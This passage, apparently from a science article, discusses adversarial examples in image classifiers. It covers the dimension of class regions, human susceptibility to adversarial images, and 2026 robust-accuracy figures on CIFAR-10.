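The 90% threshold may exaggerate the difference between networks. Robust networks are usually only 60% to 70% confident about test images they classify correctly, so the search has to push them well beyond their normal confidence. Standard networks are often more than 95% confident about ordinary images. An attacker needs only a wrong answer, whatever the network's confidence.

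In an earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) measured the dimension by starting from a training image of another class instead of static. They searched for the target class within a random flat slice through that image. In n-dimensional space, flat surfaces of dimensions a and b generally meet if a + b is at least n, as a line and a plane do in a room. So if a slice needs at least d dimensions to reach the class, the effective dimension of the class is about n − d. For a CIFAR-10 network, slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach every class, so each class had an effective dimension of more than 3,000.

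This supports the claim that the sets are high-dimensional, but the trend with robustness was the opposite. Networks with higher-dimensional sets withstood random noise and 15 kinds of image corruption better. Wider networks and larger training sets also raised the dimension, while training on random labels lowered it. Averaging the predictions of several networks was the only technique tested that both improved performance and lowered the dimension. Fort and colleagues didn't measure robustness to attacks, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other, but a low dimension can't be a general sign of a robust network. The 2026 paper doesn't cite the earlier one, although Fort and Ganguli worked on both.

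The slice method doesn't separate cause from effect either. It measures how large a set looks from the starting image, and the same set looks larger from a closer image. An attacker confined to a random d-dimensional slice also needs a perturbation only about √(n/d) times as long as in the full n-dimensional space, so a network that is easy to fool in the full space is still fairly easy to fool in a slice of 50 dimensions.

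For standard networks, the high dimension is mostly another way of describing the fact that a short step from almost any image leads to a confident wrong answer. It doesn't explain why training produces such a network. Adversarial training could have lowered the dimension and improved robustness separately, so testing the causal claim would require lowering the dimension by some other method and checking whether robustness improved. Salvatore and colleagues didn't do this, and they point out that none of their networks had been trained to have low-dimensional sets.

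### People looking at the same pixels

The number of pixels alone can't explain the vulnerability, because the same argument would apply to people, and most perturbations that fool standard networks don't fool people. The argument also needs an assumption about how the classifier responds to its inputs or how the data are spread.

Adversarial images can also affect some human judgments, though this effect is much weaker than the near-total failure of a standard network. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, built images that transferred strongly between computer models and found that they also influenced people who had only a short time to look. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that even subtle changes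 can influence human judgments.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* cites a 2023 finding that small ℓ2 perturbations of high-resolution photographs can fool people, and do so more easily when the attack targets a robust network. Images made against robust networks can mislead even people who have extra time. The paper also cites evidence that individual neurons in primates are vulnerable to adversarial images.

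Researchers disagree about how much people and standard networks have in common. In 2019, *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could reliably predict the labels machines would give to many kinds of adversarial image, including ones that look like static. A 2020 study, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement was weak and varied widely between people and images. It dropped to near chance after the researchers controlled for details such as which images they showed and which labels people could choose from. Both studies tested whether people can guess a machine's answer, not whether the images fool them.

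All these experiments may underestimate human vulnerability because they had no gradient to follow. The same limitation affects the comparison of perceptual manifolds. The figures of 10 to 20 dimensions describe photographs in a dataset, not everything that people would confidently call a cat. People still see a cat when a little static is added to a photograph in any of its 3,072 dimensions, so the set of images they would call a cat also has 3,072 dimensions in the literal sense, though its effective dimension is unknown.

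### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It ranks them by the best estimate of their robust accuracy, which is lower than the AutoAttack figure if another attack has reduced accuracy further. In a copy from April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 and classifies 93.68% of ordinary test images correctly. The 2017 network from Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

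Progress on the leaderboard has been slow. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks at this limit, none newer than 2024. The ten most robust classify an average of 93.65% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the same 2024 design in first place.

Higher figures need checking against attacks designed for the specific defence. A 2024 method called MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to it. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reported 76.63% for a network that includes randomness and had no adversarial training. Random defences require a different version of AutoAttack that averages over repeated runs of the network (20 in this case), so the result isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard,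 and no independent test has confirmed it yet.

The best estimate of human performance comes from the work behind the leading network. Three researchers on the team looked at the 2,629 altered test images that the network got wrong. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%. GPT-4, a language model that can read images, would have scored 85.31% on the same assumption. These figures measure how well people and GPT-4 classify images designed to fool a different classifier, not how they would do against attacks designed for them.

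The researchers judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer clearly showed the labelled class. For 39% of those, most people gave the same wrong answer as the network, so the limit of 8/255 is large enough to change what some of these small pictures appear to show. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, a gap of 17 percentage points on images with the same number of pixels.
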